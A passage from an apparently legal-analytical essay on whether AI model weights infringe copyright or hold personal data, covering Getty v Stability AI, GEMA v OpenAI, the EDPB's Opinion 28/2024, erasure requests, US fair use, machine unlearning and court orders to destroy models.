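Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. British law forbids a company to import an "infringing copy" of a work, or to possess one in the course of business, if the company knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. If Getty had won, the rule could have applied to British fine-tuners who keep the weights on their own computers.

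In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, so a downloaded file could qualify, but the file must have contained a copy of the work at some point. Training on the photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored any of the photographs. She contrasted the weights with a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held the copied data.

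An expert witness pointed out that the LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion models fit into 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times as large as the weights, which amount to about 0.6 bytes for each of its 5.8 billion images.

This shows that the model can't store every picture, though it could still store some. Experts on both sides agreed that such models can memorise individual images, most likely ones that occur many times in the training data. Getty never claimed that the model had memorised any of its photographs, and the judge noted that there was no evidence of it.

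### How far the judgments really conflict

The courts considered different facts. GEMA showed that simple questions made the model reproduce nine particular works, whereas Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because of how Stability had made them. A British court might well decide differently about a model that reproduces a famous photograph on request. The Munich court distinguished memorised texts from general information about language, so its judgment does not imply that weights contain every work in the training data.

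The two courts agreed more on who is responsible for outputs. LG München I held OpenAI responsible, not the user, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the model, and the prompts were simple. A user who deliberately provokes an output might take over that responsibility. In London the question came up under trade mark law, because some generated pictures included imitations of Getty's watermark. The judge rejected Stability's argument that users control what the model generates, because Stability had trained the model and could have filtered out watermarked pictures. She applied this reasoning even to versions that users download and can train further. Getty won part of its trade mark claim.

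Neither case involved an independent fine-tuner, but in the British case the High Court of Justice treated the organisations behind one base model separately. A German university group, CompVis, had put the files for the first version on its own pages. The court held that Stability was not directly liable for those downloads, even though it had paid for the computing power used to train that version, announced its release and linked to the files. Getty had chosen not to argue that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable.

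Both judgments are under appeal, according to two undated entries in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* and *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. In C-250/25, a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its chatbot (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). A ruling there would bind German courts but not British ones.

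In July 2026, the Munich court went further and ordered a defendant to stop copying five songs and the refrain of a sixth in the United States to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026). Getty had dropped its UK training claim because the training happened abroad, so Germany and the UK may differ on this point as well.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses whether model weights contain personal data. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else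 is reasonably likely to use.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the weights of a language model contain no personal data, even if its outputs do. A few months later, the European Data Protection Board said that whether a model is anonymous should be decided case by case. By the Board's test, a base model that readily tells users about a famous singer's marriages is probably not anonymous. A furniture retailer using the model couldn't change this by making it unlearn the singer, because personal data about many other people could still be extracted from the weights.

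The Board also considered what happens if the developer broke data protection law when it trained the model. It described three scenarios:

| Who runs the model | Personal data still in it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Depends on the case, including whether training and deployment have separate purposes |
| Another company | Yes | That company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the training was lawful |
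| The developer or another company | No, because the developer first made the model anonymous | None on running the model, though the law still covers any new personal data entered into it |

The retailer is in the second row. It should check where the developer got its data and whether an authority or court has found a violation. Riskier uses call for a deeper check. If the retailer never checks, it may breach its own duties, though it doesn't become responsible for the developer's violation. How well it can check depends on what the developer has published, as with the documentation rules in the AI Act.

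The last row gives developers a reason to aim for deletion. Suppression wouldn't be enough if people could still extract the data by means they are likely to use. Ordinary fine-tuning, which brought back so much in the experiments, is one of those means.

### An erasure request to the fine-tuner

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their data if, for example, it no longer needs the data or had no right to use them. If the retailer decides why and how to use the model, it can't refuse the singer's request just because another company collected the data. But the right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, and the retailer might be entitled to refuse to remove well-documented facts about a public career. A private person whose address appears on one web page has a much stronger case for erasure.

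The Regulation doesn't define erasure or mention model weights, so it is unclear whether unlearning is enough to count as erasure. One reasonable approach would be to apply the Board's test to a single person, by checking whether anyone is reasonably likely to get her data out of the unlearned model. The recovery experiments showed that current methods would often fail this test.

The answer could also depend on who has the weights. Outsiders have few ways to recover the person's data if the retailer keeps the weights on its own servers, filters her name out of the answers and repeats its tests after every round of fine-tuning, but anyone can try to recover the data if it publishes the weights. Bogen and colleagues warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removal and output blocking can't replace each other, so a careful retailer would do both and avoid telling her that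 the data are gone for good. The Board suggests letting people report personal data that a model repeats, so that developers can evaluate unlearning methods.

However well the retailer does this, it changes only its own copy. The developer still has the original documents and the base model, and other companies have their own versions, so the person must also send a request to the developer. An organisation that erases data normally has to tell anyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under that rule the developer has to tell the fine-tuner about an erasure, but the fine-tuner doesn't have to tell the developer, and the developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it.

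The retailer's one certain way to erase inherited data is to delete its model and build a new one on a base model that never contained the data, but such a base may not exist for a singer who appears all over the web.

### Pretrainers, fine-tuners and deployers in American copyright law

To find out who may have infringed, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide generative AI into eight stages. They start with creative works and continue through data, datasets, pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment and generation to alignment, which means adjusting the model and the system around it to what people want. They point out that a choice at one stage can change the copyright risk at another. They don't say who should be liable, but the stages help to separate the possible claims:

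| Company | What it may copy | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Works in the pretraining data, and any that the weights memorise | Where did it get the works, and was the copying fair use? |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training data, and the base weights with anything memorised in them | Do the weights contain a protected work? |
| Deployer | Works that appear in outputs | Is the output substantially similar to a protected work? |

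Fair use is an American defence that weighs, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A developer could therefore be liable for how it acquired books even if the companies that later use its model are not. A deployer could also be liable for showing users a whole song, even if the training was lawful.

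The fine-tuner's position depends heavily on whether memorised works in the weights count as copies. In American law, a copy must be stable enough to last more than a moment, and people must be able to perceive the work in it, either directly or with a machine. In 1998, an appeals court found that Micro Star had infringed the rights in a video game by selling files of new levels for it. The files contained none of the game's pictures, only instructions for where to show them, but the court treated the levels as unauthorised sequels. The ruling gives more support to a claim against a model that can rebuild a particular song than to a claim against a model that has learned only what songs are like.

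Suppose the retailer's base model has memorised nine of the singer's songs, and an American court considers them copies. The retailer copied the songs when it downloaded the weights. Not knowing this is no defence, but it does affect the damages. For each work registered in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of actual loss. The court can go down to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Nine songs could therefore cost the retailer between $1,800 and $1.35 million. Unlearning them as soon as it finds out should help keep the damages low.

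The developer might also be liable for infringements by other companies, for example if it encouraged them, or if it profited from them and had the power to stop them. A developer can suspend a customer if it runs the model as a service, but it has little power to stop anyone once it has published the weights.

### Whether unlearning can cure unlawful training

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that nothing done to a model afterwards can undo an infringement in its making. They grant unlearning its best possible result, a model whose answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of a model retrained without the disputed works:

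$$P^*(y\,|\,x) = P_{\text{retrained}}(y\,|\,x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Even then, they argue, the developer has already copied the works, first to build its dataset and again during training. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but doesn't undo the theft. They also argue that the weights remain a copy because someone could still recover the works from them.

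The argument about completed acts is sound only if the copying was unlawful, because lawful copying leaves no infringement to cure. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume the copying was unlawful, but the fair-use ruling in *Bartz* contradicts that assumption for training, and the Munich court accepted that the EU's exception can cover the copying needed to assemble a dataset.

Their argument about the weights is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the model answers every prompt exactly as a retrained model would. Attackers usually extract memorised text by prompting the model, and under that assumption they would find nothing that the retrained model wouldn't also give them. Something might still be recoverable from the weights in another way, since Rosati and colleagues showed that models with identical outputs can behave differently under further training. But that would have to be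 shown for the particular model and can't be inferred from its history alone.

Most importantly for fine-tuners, each company is responsible for its own completed acts. The retailer didn't collect the pretraining data. Its first infringement, if there was one, was downloading weights that contained the songs, and unlearning can't undo that either. But if unlearning really deletes the songs, the copies the retailer later makes and runs won't contain them. Deletion could therefore end the fine-tuner's infringement, which suppression might not do, but any liability the developer has for its past acts would remain.

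Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that a developer may also be in breach of contract if the licence for its training data allowed only non-commercial use, even if copyright law permits the training. Unlearning doesn't remedy that breach, but a fine-tuner who never agreed to the licence generally hasn't broken it.

They contrast their position with that of Marino and colleagues (2025), who see unlearning as a possible tool for complying with regulation. The two views can be reconciled, because one concerns liability for past conduct and the other concerns what a company does next. When a court sets damages or decides whether an infringement was wilful, it can take into account that the company unlearned the material promptly.

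In Germany, unlearning alone wouldn't prevent a court order to stop infringing. LG München I applied the usual rule that a past infringement creates a presumption of repetition, which only a formal promise backed by a penalty can remove. Its order covers GPT-4, although OpenAI had withdrawn that model from its German chatbot service months earlier. The court also refused to give OpenAI six months to adapt, because OpenAI had known of GEMA's complaint for over a year and said it could train a new model in half that time.

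### Output filters and orders to destroy models

Stability blocked prompts effectively enough that Getty dropped its claim over outputs. For a deployer concerned only with what users see, a filter may be cheaper and more reliable than unlearning, but it leaves any copy in the weights.

An authority can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. The European Data Protection Board considers that authorities may order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model if this is proportionate.

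Destroying a model eliminates any residual associations in the copies destroyed, but it also removes everything lawful the model had learned. It makes most sense for a small model built almost entirely from unlawful data, as Everalbum's were. For a base model that memorised nine songs among billions of documents, retraining without the songs or paying for a licence would usually be more proportionate. The Munich court mentioned both options.

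Such an order could harm fine-tuners who had no part in the case. If the developer runs the model as a service, fine-tuners lose access to it, and any LoRA adapters they trained for it become useless. If the developer published the weights, an order against the developer alone doesn't oblige other companies to delete their copies. The songwriters would have to pursue those companies one by one, and each could argue that its copy had already unlearned the songs.
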